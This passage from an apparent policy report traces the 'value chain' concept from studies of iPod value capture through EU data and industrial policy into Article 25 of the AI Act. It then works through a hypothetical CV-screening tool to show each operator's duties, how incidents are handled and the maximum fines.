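Apple's $80 was more than the price of any component. Toshiba sold the hard drive for $73 but had to pay for labour, parts and materials, and Linden and colleagues estimated its gross profit at about $19. Inventec, the Taiwanese company that assembled the iPod in China, received $3.70, of which about 11 cents was gross profit.

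These figures are for gross profit because companies seldom publish what they pay the workers who make a product. The two measures differ by exactly that amount:

value added = sales − purchased inputs

gross profit = sales − purchased inputs − direct labour

Assembly workers' wages are therefore part of China's value added but are not included in the study's estimate of who captured value. Linden and colleagues acknowledged this and thought that assembly in China added a few dollars at most, while each iPod sold in the United States increased the recorded US trade deficit with China by about $150.

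They could assign $190 of the $299 to countries: $163 to the United States, $26 to Japan and $1 to South Korea. The other $109 was suppliers' costs, which would include further wages and the profits of other suppliers. The American share includes the $75 that went to distributors and shops, so it depends on where the iPod was sold. If Japanese companies had distributed and sold the same iPod in Japan, the estimate would be $88 for the United States and $101 for Japan.

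The estimates for individual suppliers are also rough. The study applied Toshiba's company-wide margin of 26.5% to the hard drive, although Toshiba also made products ranging from memory chips to power station equipment. Western Digital, which made only hard drives, had a margin of 19.1%, which would put the gross profit on the drive at $14 instead of $19. Several components also had no supplier's mark.

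A teardown shows what the parts cost, but not how much of Apple's $80 comes from the design, the software, the brand or its bargaining power over suppliers. Some intangibles are also hidden inside components. One chip maker licensed part of its design from the British company ARM for somewhere between $0.35 and $2.00 a chip. Nearly all of this fee was profit for ARM, but nobody could have found it by examining the chip. Most of the CV tool's costs are also intangible, and it has no physical device to take apart.

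*Who profits from innovation in global value chains?* (Dedrick, Kraemer and Linden, 2010) compared iPods with notebook computers and found that notebook makers captured a smaller share of the value from innovation than Apple did. It attributed the difference partly to bargaining power and to how well each company could keep the gains from its innovations. A company whose name is on the product therefore does not always capture the largest share. *Capturing Value in Global Networks*, the same team's later study of the iPad and iPhone, again found little value in assembly and warned suppliers against depending heavily on one customer such as Apple.

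### Law as part of the chain

Most of this research treats law as a background condition that firms respond to. *The role of law in global value chains* (Baars, Bair, Campling and colleagues, 2016) argues that law helps create the chains. The article is a research manifesto by twenty scholars, including lawyers, sociologists and political economists.

The argument begins with the legal right to exclude others from something. This right is worth little if they can get a substitute, but if they need the thing itself, the owner can demand a high price or other concessions. The value added that economists record for a firm therefore depends partly on what the law lets the firm withhold. The manifesto's clearest example is TRIPS, the 1990s agreement on intellectual property. Before it, countries such as India, Brazil and Egypt could develop competing drugs from the same compounds that multinational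 companies sold. The agreement let those companies keep their prices higher around the world, so the change in rules also changed how income from the same drugs was distributed.

Labour law can weaken workers' bargaining position. Some governments forbid trade unions in the special zones where factories produce for export. If that keeps wages down, it also lowers the workers' measured value added, which includes their wages. A low figure may then reflect their weak bargaining position more than the usefulness of their work.

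Law can also shape a chain. A company may buy from independent contractors instead of opening its own factory because it is harder to hold a buyer liable for a contractor's accidents and debts. Baars and colleagues point out that four of the five forms of governance rest on contract, and only hierarchy rests on ownership. They ask whether national contract law is adequate for a network of firms that are legally independent but directed by one company.

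Large companies also influence regulation by lobbying, writing codes that their suppliers must follow and designing transactions to suit legal categories. The legal scholar Doreen McBarnet calls this last practice "creative compliance". It could matter under the AI Act because a company's role depends partly on whose name is on a system and what purpose its instructions specify, and companies can arrange both by contract.

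States also compete over the rules that form part of a chain's institutional background. According to research by Amy Quark that Bair summarises, the US government has long played a leading part in defining the standards and tests for cotton quality. As China became the largest importer, it used its buying power to win revised standards and a larger say in setting them, though it did not displace the United States.

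The model maker's position in the running example also depends partly on law. Contract terms and trade secret protection help it sell access to a model while keeping the model itself and its training details private. A law that entitled the Dutch firm to some of those details would change what each side could demand of the other, even if the technology and the price stayed the same.

The manifesto offers less evidence on how much law matters. It calls itself preliminary, and much of it describes projects then under way. It accepts that the weight of any particular rule is an empirical question, and that legal and economic causes are hard to separate. It also defines "law" to include voluntary codes, industry standards and arrangements between companies. Under that definition, the claim that law shapes chains is almost trivially true, since every purchase involves a contract. The claim that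 particular rules change who gains is more interesting, and the drug patents support it better than the general argument does.

Researchers who study global value chains disagree about what value is. Some follow Marx, for whom it comes from labour, while others see profits as a reward for innovation or a result of bargaining power. The researchers also caution that a global value chain is a way of describing the world, not an object in it, and that the description can make political choices look inevitable.

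How a value chain is described affects who seems responsible. A later article, *Global Value Chains, Labor Rights, and the Nature of Transnational Law*, describes these chains as resting on "hierarchical international firm networks". That wording implies that somebody is in charge, whereas the 2005 theory also allows for market links over which hardly anyone has control. According to Baars and colleagues, Israel, the Netherlands and some US states have made domestic firms jointly liable for their contractors' breaches of labour law. The EU's due-diligence law also concerns harm elsewhere in a chain. Three members of the group were studying how far such liability rests on claims about the lead firm's control. If it does, a court or legislator has to establish how much control the company has over the link where the harm occurred.

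## The documentary record: how the term entered EU policy and the AI Act

"Value chain" was a common term in EU industrial policy before it became part of the AI Act. Officials at the European Commission used it in 2013 and 2014 to describe how Europe could profit from data. By 2020 they were also using it to discuss which companies should be responsible for unsafe products. The AI Act uses the term in this second sense, and the European Parliament put it in the heading of what is now Article 25.

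### Profiting from data

In 2013 the Commission's department for digital policy, DG CONNECT, had a Data Value Chain Unit. Its head, Márta Nagy-Rothengass, said in a talk titled *Data value chain in Europe* that the unit aimed to extract "the maximum value from data". She expected this to make businesses and public services more efficient and to create openings for small companies.

The European Commission's *A European strategy on the data value chain* (2014) sets out the unit's plans and treats data as a raw material to which companies add value in layers. One company might check the data, another combine it with other data, a third analyse it and a fourth sell the result. One example was Climpact, which helped businesses anticipate how the weather would affect them. Much useful data is a by-product of another activity, so the Commission wanted companies and public bodies to produce it in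 a form that others could reuse.

The European Commission's reasons for the strategy were mostly economic. It cited a forecast that worldwide sales of "big data" technology and services would grow from $3.2 billion in 2010 to $16.9 billion in 2015, and warned that large American companies were already investing. It listed a favourable legal environment among the conditions for extracting value from data, along with skills, infrastructure and technical standards. It also discussed privacy and security, partly because people who distrust a service are less likely to share data with it.

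In a footnote to the strategy's diagram, the Commission acknowledges that the data value chain "is not a linear process" and has many potential loops, most of which it left out to keep the picture clear. The omission did little harm in a chart about economic growth, but if a law that assigns duties by position in a chain also leaves out the loops, nobody could be responsible for what happens in them.

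The European Commission's official plan, *Towards a thriving data-driven economy* (2014), followed in July. The term "data value chain" appears in it once, in a passage on re-use. Companies can use the same data many times without depleting it, and the Commission described this repeated creation of value as the core of the concept. Its example was location data from mobile phones in cars, which can also provide live traffic information.

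The plan does not mention Porter, and its value chain is quite different from his. Porter's chain belongs to one firm and ends in that firm's margin, whereas the Commission's ran through the whole economy and was supposed to end in growth and jobs. The plan also uses "supply chains" once, for the data businesses that small companies might set up with EU help, and it is unclear what difference in meaning the Commission intended. The Commission separately promised to consult on who owns data and who is liable for supplying it, but did not connect either question to the value chain.

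### Choosing industries to support

The term soon spread from data to industry in general. In 2018 the Commission set up an advisory forum to identify "strategic value chains", industries in which several governments and many companies might usefully invest together. The EU had already chosen batteries, microelectronics and high-performance computing for joint investment. In November 2019 the forum recommended six more industries, including hydrogen, cybersecurity, smart health and self-driving vehicles. AI was not one of the six, although several of them depend on it.

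A strategic value chain covers all the stages of an industry, whoever owns the companies involved. The forum was concerned with whether Europe could keep or win the important stages. That is closer to Gereffi's interest in how countries move into better-paid work than to Porter's in why one firm earns more than its rival. Being on the list improved a value chain's chance of receiving public money but created no legal duty.

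In its first AI strategy, the communication *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* of April 2018, the Commission set out plans for investment and promised to examine whether the existing rules on safety and liability were adequate. In December it agreed a "coordinated plan" with the member states, which contained about 70 joint actions. It published its findings on safety and liability in February 2020, on the same day as its better-known *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*.

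### The White Paper of 2020

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is a consultation paper that sets out the options for a future law. Its two main parts cover an "ecosystem of excellence" (research, skills and investment) and an "ecosystem of trust" (regulation).

The vocabulary differs according to the subject:

| Subject of the passage | "Value chain" | "Supply chain" |
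| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment, research and industrial strength | 4 | 0 |
| Environmental impact | 0 | 1 |
| Responsibility, liability and cooperation between companies | 0 | 4 |

The European Commission wanted to mobilise resources "along the entire value chain, starting in research and innovation". It also hoped that Europe would strengthen its position in the chain from hardware to software and services, and that the coordinated plan would help maximise investment in "the AI value chain". A fourth use of the term refers to food and farming. These passages reflected a concern that Europe was falling behind. By the Commission's figures, investment in AI in 2016 was about €3.2 billion in Europe, €6.5 billion in Asia and €12.1 billion in North America.

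The Commission uses "supply chain" mainly when discussing gaps in the law. For example, the rule that the producer is responsible for the whole product could become unclear if another company added AI after the product had gone on sale. The EU's product liability law applied only to producers and left the liability of everyone else "in the supply chain" to national law.

When the Commission considered who should have duties under a new AI law, it wrote of the many actors in the "lifecycle" of an AI system, such as developers, deployers, importers and distributors, but used neither term. It proposed that each duty should fall on whoever is "best placed" to deal with the risk. A developer may be best placed to prevent risks that arise during development but have little control once customers are using the system, in which case the duty should fall on the deployer.

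The White Paper names recruitment as a use of AI that would always be high-risk, so the new law would have covered the CV tool in the running example. The principle of the best-placed actor would probably require the Dutch software firm to test whether its tool ranks older applicants fairly. The German retailer would have to make sure that its recruiters do not simply accept the ranking. The US model maker would have duties for any risks that only it could reduce. The principle does not depend on who earns the most, so a firm with a tiny margin could be the best placed to prevent a harm.

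The table shows the Commission keeping the industrial and legal vocabularies apart, but with only nine instances in all, this could easily be an accident of who drafted which part. The other document from the same day also makes a deliberate distinction unlikely.

### The same advice in both vocabularies

The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which accompanied the White Paper, uses the term "value chain" to discuss responsibility. The Commission wrote that the producer who places a product on the market remains responsible for its safety, "no matter how complex the value chain is". It added that such complexity was not new, since computers and transport systems also combine the work of many companies.

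The law already required some companies to pass safety information to the next one. Under the Lifts Directive, for example, whoever designs and manufactures a lift must give the installer the documents needed to install and test it safely. The European Commission suggested that more complex technologies might need explicit rules of this type. Each actor "in the value chain" with an effect on safety, such as a software producer, would take responsibility for its part and pass the necessary information to the next. In the running example, the US company would have to give the Dutch firm the necessary information about the model, and the Dutch firm would have to do the same for the German retailer. This is quite close to what Article 25 later required of suppliers.

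The Commission used both terms in making this suggestion. It proposed cooperation between businesses "in the supply chain" because of "even more complex value chains". The White Paper summarises the same advice but refers to the increasing complexity of "supply chains". Nothing else in the advice changed, so these drafters seem to have used the terms interchangeably.

The report's discussion of liability is closer to economics. The European Commission thought companies should know their liability risks "throughout the value chain" so that they could reduce or insure against them. It also pointed out that liability gives companies an incentive to avoid causing harm, such as the age bias that the Dutch firm had no commercial reason to test for. But the report does not examine how income is divided among the companies in a chain, which is what the economists had developed the term to study.

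### Parliament asks for a law

The European Parliament cannot formally propose most EU laws, but it can ask the Commission to do so. On 20 October 2020, it voted 559 to 44, with 88 abstentions, to ask for a law on the ethics of AI (European Parliament, *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies*, 2020).

Members wanted the law to apply from development through to use, but their wording varied. The Legal Affairs Committee's motion, in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), called for rules on "all relevant stages, namely the development, the deployment and the use" of the technology. In the paragraph on accountability, the committee wanted everyone in the "development and supply chains" of AI products to be legally accountable. It used "supply chain" again when discussing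 environmental harm, as the Commission had.

Other members did use the term "value chain". Parltrack, a website that republishes Parliament's records, lists an amendment to one committee's draft opinion on the resolution, under which the rules should apply "across the value chain, namely development, deployment and use". Parltrack (2020) also lists an amendment of 15 September, in a separate file before the Legal Affairs Committee, that called for a legal framework covering "the entire value chain".

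Both amendments treat the value chain as a series of stages that an AI system goes through, which the White Paper had called its lifecycle. Covering every stage means that no period in a system's life is outside the law. It does not settle which company is responsible, because a company may be active at several stages and may share a stage with others. For example, the Dutch firm develops the CV tool and keeps updating it while the retailer is using it.

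Lawyers who wrote about the coming law used the term in yet another way, to cover everyone with duties under it. *EU Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* appeared on the Kluwer Competition Law Blog on 16 April 2021, five days before the official proposal. It described duties for actors "at different parts of the value chain", from providers to manufacturers, importers, distributors and users. These are the roles of EU product law, with the user added.

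### From Article 28 to Article 25

The Commission adopted its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. According to the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, the proposal served the White Paper's second aim, trust, and took account of Parliament's resolution. The White Paper had used "value chain" under its first aim, excellence, but the proposal applied the term to people with legal duties. The memorandum describes users, importers, distributors and authorised representatives as participants across "the AI value chain".

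Article 25 began as Article 28 of this proposal, which already contained the rule, adapted from product law, that another business can become the provider of a high-risk system by rebranding or modifying it. The article's title, "Obligations of distributors, importers, users or any other third-party", did not include the word "chain".

The term did appear in recital 60. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its reasons. They help courts interpret the articles but do not create duties by themselves. Under recital 60, companies that supply software, data or pre-trained models should cooperate "as appropriate" with providers and users because the AI value chain is complex. No article made this cooperation compulsory. If the proposal had become law unchanged, the Dutch firm could have cited the recital when asking the US model maker for information, but the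 recital would not have obliged the model maker to provide any.

Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, then worked on the proposal separately. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) was the Council's first partial draft. Slovenia wrote it while chairing the Council's meetings, after eighteen member states had sent written comments. According to the cover note of 29 November, the definitions of provider, user and other actors had changed "to better explain their roles and obligations within the AI value chain".

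The same draft contained a new Article 52a, which treated general-purpose AI systems as having no intended purpose, so supplying or using one would not trigger any of the Act's requirements. The CV tool would still have been high-risk, because the Dutch firm gives it a purpose. But the US company would have had no duties under the Act when it supplied a general-purpose system for others to build on. The Council of the European Union thus exempted the upstream supply of these systems in the same draft that described the actors as members of one AI value chain, so using the term did not commit it to spreading duties along the chain.

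In September 2022, Engler and Renda's *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* criticised the draft law for relying on a "linear view" of the industry, in which one company places a system on the market and is responsible for it. The Commission had conceded in 2014 that the data value chain was not linear, but its proposal for the AI Act was modelled on product law, which centres on a single manufacturer.

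The Council agreed its position in December 2022. It had given up the exemption and wanted some requirements to apply to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. The Council explained that companies develop and distribute AI through complex value chains, and that it had tried to clarify who was responsible for what. It moved the rule on changes of role to a new Article 23a, whose title, "Conditions for other persons to be subject to the obligations of a provider", does not mention a value chain either.

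Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. It kept the numbering of Article 28 but changed the title to "Responsibilities along the AI value chain", followed by a list of the parties concerned. It also added duties for the makers of "foundation models", its term for large models on which others can build. In the negotiations that followed, Parliament and the Council dropped the list from the title and kept the rest.

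| Text | Article | Title |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | 28 | Obligations of distributors, importers, users or any other third-party |
| Council position, December 2022 | 23a | Conditions for other persons to be subject to the obligations of a provider |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | 28 | Responsibilities along the AI value chain, followed by a list of parties |
| Final Act, 2024 | 25 | Responsibilities along the AI value chain |

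The Commission brought the term into the bill, and Parliament put it into the title. The titles do not show which member or adviser suggested it. The change from "obligations" to "responsibilities" along a chain fits the broader final article, which also covers what component suppliers must do for the provider. The earlier titles covered only some of the parties or only the change of role.

Several recitals of the final Act also use the term. Recital 83 gives the complexity of the value chain as the reason for clarifying the roles of operators such as importers and distributors. Recital 88 concerns companies that supply tools, services and components to a provider. According to Recital 101, makers of general-purpose models have "a particular role and responsibility along the AI value chain", because other companies build systems on their models. This recital explains the duties of the US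 company, whose product the 2021 Council draft would have exempted.

The Act still uses "supply chain" in its definition of a distributor, as earlier product laws do. The drafters most likely copied this definition from the template and wrote the passages on components and models afresh. Nothing in the Act places the distributor and the model maker in separate chains.

### Whether the drafters borrowed from economics

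Casanovas (2025) argues in *The Artificial Intelligence Value Chain* that an economic concept became a legal one through continued use in policy documents and legal texts. The dates fit this account. The term was in the name of a Commission unit by 2013, in plans for AI investment by 2020, and in the title of an article in 2023. One plausible route is through DG CONNECT, which had housed the Data Value Chain Unit and also led the Commission's work on the AI Act.

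A sequence of texts cannot show why a drafter chose a word. The drafters may have taken the term in recital 60 from their department's earlier plans, from product safety law, from consultants, or from ordinary business English, in which "value chain" often means little more than "all the companies involved". Showing that they had Porter in mind would take other evidence, such as a citation, a drafting note or the recollection of someone who was there. Neither the White Paper nor the data plan of July 2014 mentions him.

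The drafters' use of the term also suggests that they borrowed a word more than a theory. If they had adopted Porter's method, one would expect some interest in what each activity costs and what it is worth to the buyer. If they had adopted Gereffi's, one would expect a test for identifying the lead firm. Article 25 depends on neither. It depends on whose name is on a system, who has modified it and who supplies its parts, all of which a regulator can establish without knowing anyone's profit or bargaining power. This is closer to a supply chain, which fits the 2020 report on safety and liability, where "value chain" and "supply chain" are used interchangeably.

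Recital 85 is a partial exception. It deals with general-purpose AI systems used in high-risk settings, and its stated aim is "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain". Researchers on global value chains had long asked whether companies share the gains from production fairly, and the recital applies a similar idea to responsibilities. However, it offers no measure of fairness, and its wording does not show that the drafters had read that research.

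### The term since the Act

Both uses of the term have continued since the Act became law. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on which companies count as providers of general-purpose models, and outside experts completed a voluntary code of practice to help those providers comply. The code's transparency chapter repeats recital 101's point that model makers have a particular responsibility along the AI value chain because others build systems on their models. The chapter uses the term in its regulatory sense, to support a demand for documentation that the model's customers can use.

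The industrial meaning returned in a series of programmes on competitiveness. The Competitiveness Compass of January 2025 was a general economic plan. The AI Continent Action Plan of April aimed to build up European AI and announced a law on cloud computing and AI development. The Apply AI Strategy of October aimed to get more organisations to use AI. Casanovas reads these programmes partly as a response to the United States, where the Trump administration was removing rules to secure American dominance in AI.

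The Commission's use of the two terms remained loose. In 2020 it used "lifecycle" when discussing who should have legal duties, and "value chain" for the path from research to industry. By 2025 it was using "life cycle" for the industrial path as well. In the Compass, it promised a law on advanced materials that would support their "whole life cycle", from research and start-ups to manufacturing and deployment.

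The Action Plan also linked the AI Act to competitiveness. In a passage that Casanovas quotes, the Commission listed a large single market with one set of safety rules, including the Act, among the strengths on which European AI could build. A company that complies with the Act can sell in 27 countries without adapting its product to 27 national laws. The Dutch firm would benefit only if this saved it more than it spends on complying.

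In November 2025 the Commission proposed to reduce that spending through the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of a larger effort to simplify EU law. According to Casanovas, the Commission expected its ten simplification packages of 2025 to cut recurring administrative costs by €11.9 billion, with the digital package contributing €1.2 billion a year. He found that the proposal kept the AI value chain as a basic concept of the Act and, if anything, reinforced it. The Commission was now counting companies' duties under digital law as a cost to be reduced, which is also how they would appear in Porter's chain.

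## The legal text: who has which duties under the AI Act

Article 3 of the AI Act defines 70 terms, but "value chain" is not one of them. The phrase appears in the heading of Article 25 and in a few other places, such as the definition of systemic risk, where it means the route by which a problem in one model can spread to many systems. The Act gives most duties to "operators", meaning providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. Under the amended text, which Osborne Clarke publishes with the 2026 changes marked, a company becomes an operator by taking a specific action, such as supplying a system under its own name.

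None of these triggers depends on price, profit or value added. If the US model maker raised the annual fee it charges the Dutch firm from €1.5 million to €7 million, the Dutch firm's value added would fall from €8.5 million to €3 million, less than half the model maker's. The Dutch firm would still be the tool's provider and have the same duties.

| Role | Trigger | Before sale or first use | Afterwards | Maximum fine |
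| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Supplies a system, or puts its own into use, under its own name | Meet the design requirements, run a quality management system, assess conformity, sign the declaration, affix the CE mark, register | Keep documents and logs, monitor, correct or recall, inform others | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Authorised representative | Accepts a written mandate from a provider outside the EU | Check that the provider has done the assessment and paperwork | Keep the documents, answer authorities, resign if the provider breaks the rules | €15 million or 3% |
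| Importer | Places on the EU market a system with the name of someone established outside the EU | Check the assessment, paperwork and representative; add its own name | Keep copies, cooperate with authorities | €15 million or 3% |
| Distributor | Supplies a system in the EU without being its provider or importer | Check the mark, papers, names and quality management system | Correct or recall, or make sure that others do | €15 million or 3% |
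| Product manufacturer | Supplies a high-risk safety component with its product, under its own name | As for a provider | As for a provider | As for a provider |
| Deployer | Uses a system under its own authority, other than privately | Assign competent people to oversee it, inform workers | Follow the instructions, monitor, keep logs, inform the people affected | €15 million or 3% |
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Supplies a model under its own name | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the training content | Keep the documents up to date; for the riskiest models, also manage risks and report incidents | €15 million or 3% |

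The AI Act adds two new roles, the provider of a general-purpose model and the deployer, to those it takes from the New Legislative Framework. The role of product manufacturer links the Act to that framework, since a company already responsible for a product under other legislation also takes on a provider's duties for the AI inside it.

### The provider of the CV tool

Articles 16 to 21 set out the Dutch firm's duties, which start on 2 December 2027. Before selling the tool, the firm must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, also requires providers to have practices to detect, prevent and correct biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. The firm would therefore have to test how its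 tool ranks older applicants, which it had no commercial reason to do.

Some of these requirements concern work that other companies did. For example, the firm must, where appropriate, protect the tool against attackers who tamper with training data or pre-trained components. It must deal with these risks even if they arise before it receives the component.

The firm also needs a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures covering at least thirteen subjects, including acquiring and labelling data, designing and testing the system, managing resources, monitoring the system after sale and dividing responsibilities among staff. Product law requires a manufacturer to have an approved quality system only under some assessment procedures, but every provider of a high-risk AI system must have a quality management system. The list of subjects is the closest the Act comes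 to Porter's value chain, because it covers activities inside one firm from inputs to after-sales service. Its purpose is different, because a regulator uses it to check whether the firm controls each activity.

The Dutch firm then carries out the conformity assessment itself, signs the declaration and registers the tool in an EU database. It assumes responsibility for meeting the design requirements by drawing up the declaration. The firm supplies the tool digitally, so the CE mark can be digital, as long as users can easily reach the mark through the interface.

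After the sale, the firm must keep the documentation for ten years and any logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the tool does not comply, it must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it. As a small company, it may use a simplified form for the technical documentation. It may also simplify parts of its quality management system if it has no partner or linked companies.

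### The importer variant

The Canadian vendor has the same duties as the Dutch firm, but must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU, a step that most product laws leave optional. The representative checks that the vendor has done the assessment and drawn up the declaration and technical documentation, and keeps these documents for ten years. Authorities may contact the representative instead of the vendor. If the representative has reason to think that the vendor is breaking the rules, it must resign and immediately tell the authority why, which leaves the authority with one fewer contact in the EU.

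*Article 23* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists four checks that the Belgian importer must make: that the vendor has carried out the assessment, written the technical documentation, supplied the mark, declaration and instructions, and appointed a representative. As in product law, the importer must hold the tool back if it has sufficient reason to doubt the tool's compliance. It must also make sure that storage and transport do not affect compliance, a duty that is relevant to physical goods such as kettles but has little application to software that runs over the internet.

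The Spanish reseller must check the mark, the declaration, the instructions and the names of the vendor and importer, as it would for an ordinary product such as a kettle. It must also verify that the vendor has a quality management system. This is harder because the reseller cannot tell by inspecting the product, and the Act does not explain how else to check. Once the tool is on sale, the reseller must act if the information it has suggests that the tool does not comply.

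### Product manufacturers

If a lift manufacturer buys an AI system that keeps the doors from closing on passengers and sells it with the lift under its own name, Article 25(3) makes the manufacturer the system's provider, even though another company developed it. The same applies if the system goes into use under the manufacturer's name after the lift has been sold. Software that only shortens waiting times would not normally count as a safety component, unless its failure could endanger people.

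This rule no longer applies to machinery. To avoid overlapping requirements, the European Union moved machinery to the group of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly. The Commission must add comparable AI requirements to the machinery legislation by August 2028.

### The deployer

Under Article 26, the German retailer must use the tool according to the instructions and assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. A recruiter who is not allowed to depart from the ranking would lack that authority.

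Some of the retailer's duties depend on what it controls. For example, it writes the job descriptions, so it must make sure that they are relevant to the tool's purpose. The retailer keeps the logs if the tool runs on its own computers, but the Dutch firm keeps them if it hosts the tool and controls the logs. Researchers on global value chains also use control to identify a lead firm, but these duties depend only on who controls a particular file or input, which is much easier to establish than who controls a chain.

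The retailer must tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. If it also uses the tool to choose which staff to promote, it must inform the staff and their representatives beforehand.

Article 27, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, requires some deployers to assess how a system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that bought the CV tool would therefore need an assessment, while the grocery retailer does not, even though the tool could harm applicants to either in the same way.

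### The provider of the model

The US company has four duties under Article 53, and they do not depend on whether its customers rank CVs or suggest recipes. It must:

- keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and for national authorities;
- give companies that build systems on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for owners who have reserved their rights;
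- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

It must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU. None of these duties involves a conformity assessment or a CE mark. If the company released the model under a free and open-source licence and published its parameters, architecture and information on its use, it would still need the copyright policy and the training summary, but not the documentation or the representative.

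Stricter rules apply to models with *systemic risk*, a category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach that figure in about 29 days. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. Unless the model is an exception, the company must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its physical infrastructure. Model makers lose the open-source exemptions once their model meets the conditions for the category, even before any finding of systemic risk.

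Models already on the market when these duties took effect in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

### When the tool goes wrong

Suppose that in 2028 the German retailer, following the instructions, finds that the tool ranks nearly every applicant over 55 in the bottom half. If this puts their fundamental rights at risk, the duties of the companies in the importer variant fit together as follows:

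1. The retailer stops using the tool and informs the vendor or reseller, as well as the national authority that supervises the market. If the ranking has already led to unlawful discrimination, this is a "serious incident", and the retailer must immediately tell the vendor first, then the importer or reseller and the authority.
2. The vendor investigates with the retailer and fixes, withdraws, disables or recalls the tool. It informs the authority, its representative, the importer, the reseller and, where applicable, other deployers.
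3. The importer places no more copies on the market until the tool complies.
4. The reseller stops selling the tool. It also corrects or recalls the copies it has sold, or makes sure that the vendor or importer does.

In the main example, the retailer deals directly with the Dutch firm, so the last two steps do not apply. Neither Article 20 nor Article 26 requires anyone to tell the US model maker, even if the fault lies in its model and affects many other tools. A company whose model has systemic risk must keep track of serious incidents, but it might not hear about them unless its customers choose to report them or have agreed to.

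### One company in two roles

If the Dutch firm uses its own tool to hire programmers, it is both provider and deployer. It must then fulfil all the duties of a provider, and also assign people to oversee the tool and inform its own applicants. A company cannot be both importer and distributor of the same system, because the definition of a distributor excludes the importer. The definitions do not prevent the Belgian importer from also being the vendor's authorised representative, in which case it would have to verify its own appointment.

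If the US company built a CV tool on its own model, sold it to employers and used it for its own hiring, it would be the provider of a model, the provider of a high-risk system and a deployer. National authorities supervise the Dutch firm's tool, but the AI Office would have sole authority over the US company's tool, because the same company made both the tool and the model.

The Digital Omnibus extended this rule to models and systems from different companies in the same corporate group. Common ownership therefore affects supervision but doesn't change the duties. In Gereffi's theory, common ownership similarly distinguishes hierarchy from the other forms of chain governance.

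### Fines

The maximum fine for most breaches is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. According to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, the higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small, medium-sized and somewhat larger "mid-cap" companies. The table applies these rules to the example. The turnovers are invented, except for the Dutch firm's €10 million, which comes from the earlier calculation.

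| Company | Turnover | 3% of turnover | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US model maker | €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |
| German retailer | €5 billion | €150 million | €150 million |
| Dutch software firm | €10 million | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| Spanish reseller | €10 million | €300,000 | €300,000 |

The retailer's maximum fine is high because of its grocery sales, which are unrelated to the tool. The Dutch firm and the reseller face the same maximum, although their shares of the value could be very different. If the reseller pays €9 million for the goods it sells, its value added is at most €1 million, compared with the Dutch firm's €8.5 million. The maximum fine would then equal at least 30% of the reseller's value added but about 3.5% of the Dutch firm's.

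When an authority decides how much of the maximum fine to impose, it must consider all relevant circumstances, which can include the company's size, its market share and what it gained or saved by breaking the rules. The €100,000 the Dutch firm saved by skipping the age test could therefore increase its fine. But if the maximum is €300,000, the threat of a fine alone justifies the test only if the firm thinks it has more than a one-in-three chance of receiving the full amount. Having to withdraw the tool, which brings in €10 million a year, is a much bigger threat.

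The lower ceiling applies only to fines under Article 99. The Commission fines providers of general-purpose models under Article 101, where the higher figure always applies, even for small companies. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined up to €60,000 as the provider of a high-risk system, but up to €15 million as the provider of a general-purpose model. The Commission would have to show intent or negligence and keep the fine proportionate, so the start-up would probably not receive the maximum.

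Whatever their role, operators also face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover for a prohibited practice, and up to €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or misleading information. Article 99 lists no fine for skipping the fundamental-rights assessment, so a city council that skipped it would face whatever penalty national law provides. Each member state decides whether and to what extent public bodies can be fined.

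### Activities without a role

An economist would also include making chips, hosting software and labelling data in the tool's value chain. Companies that do only this kind of work have no role of their own under the Act, though they would acquire one by supplying an AI system under their own name.

*Chip making* is relevant to the Act only indirectly. The amount of computation used to train a model helps determine whether it has systemic risk, but the resulting duties fall on the model's provider. The Act does not require chip makers to check who buys their chips or what the buyers train.

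*Cloud hosting* is similar. The Finnish data centre contributed €0.6 million of the €10 million that employers paid in the earlier calculation, but it has no role under the Act, whereas the Belgian importer has one however small its margin. If the US model has systemic risk, its maker must ensure that the model's physical infrastructure is secure, and would have to contract with the data centre for the necessary protection. The provider of a high-risk system must also include security of supply in its quality management system, which could mean planning for the loss of its host.

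*Data labelling* is marking examples so that a model can learn from them, for instance by recording which CVs led to successful hires. The provider of a high-risk system must have procedures for labelling and use data that meets the Act's quality criteria. These rules protect the quality of the data but do not cover labellers' pay or working conditions.

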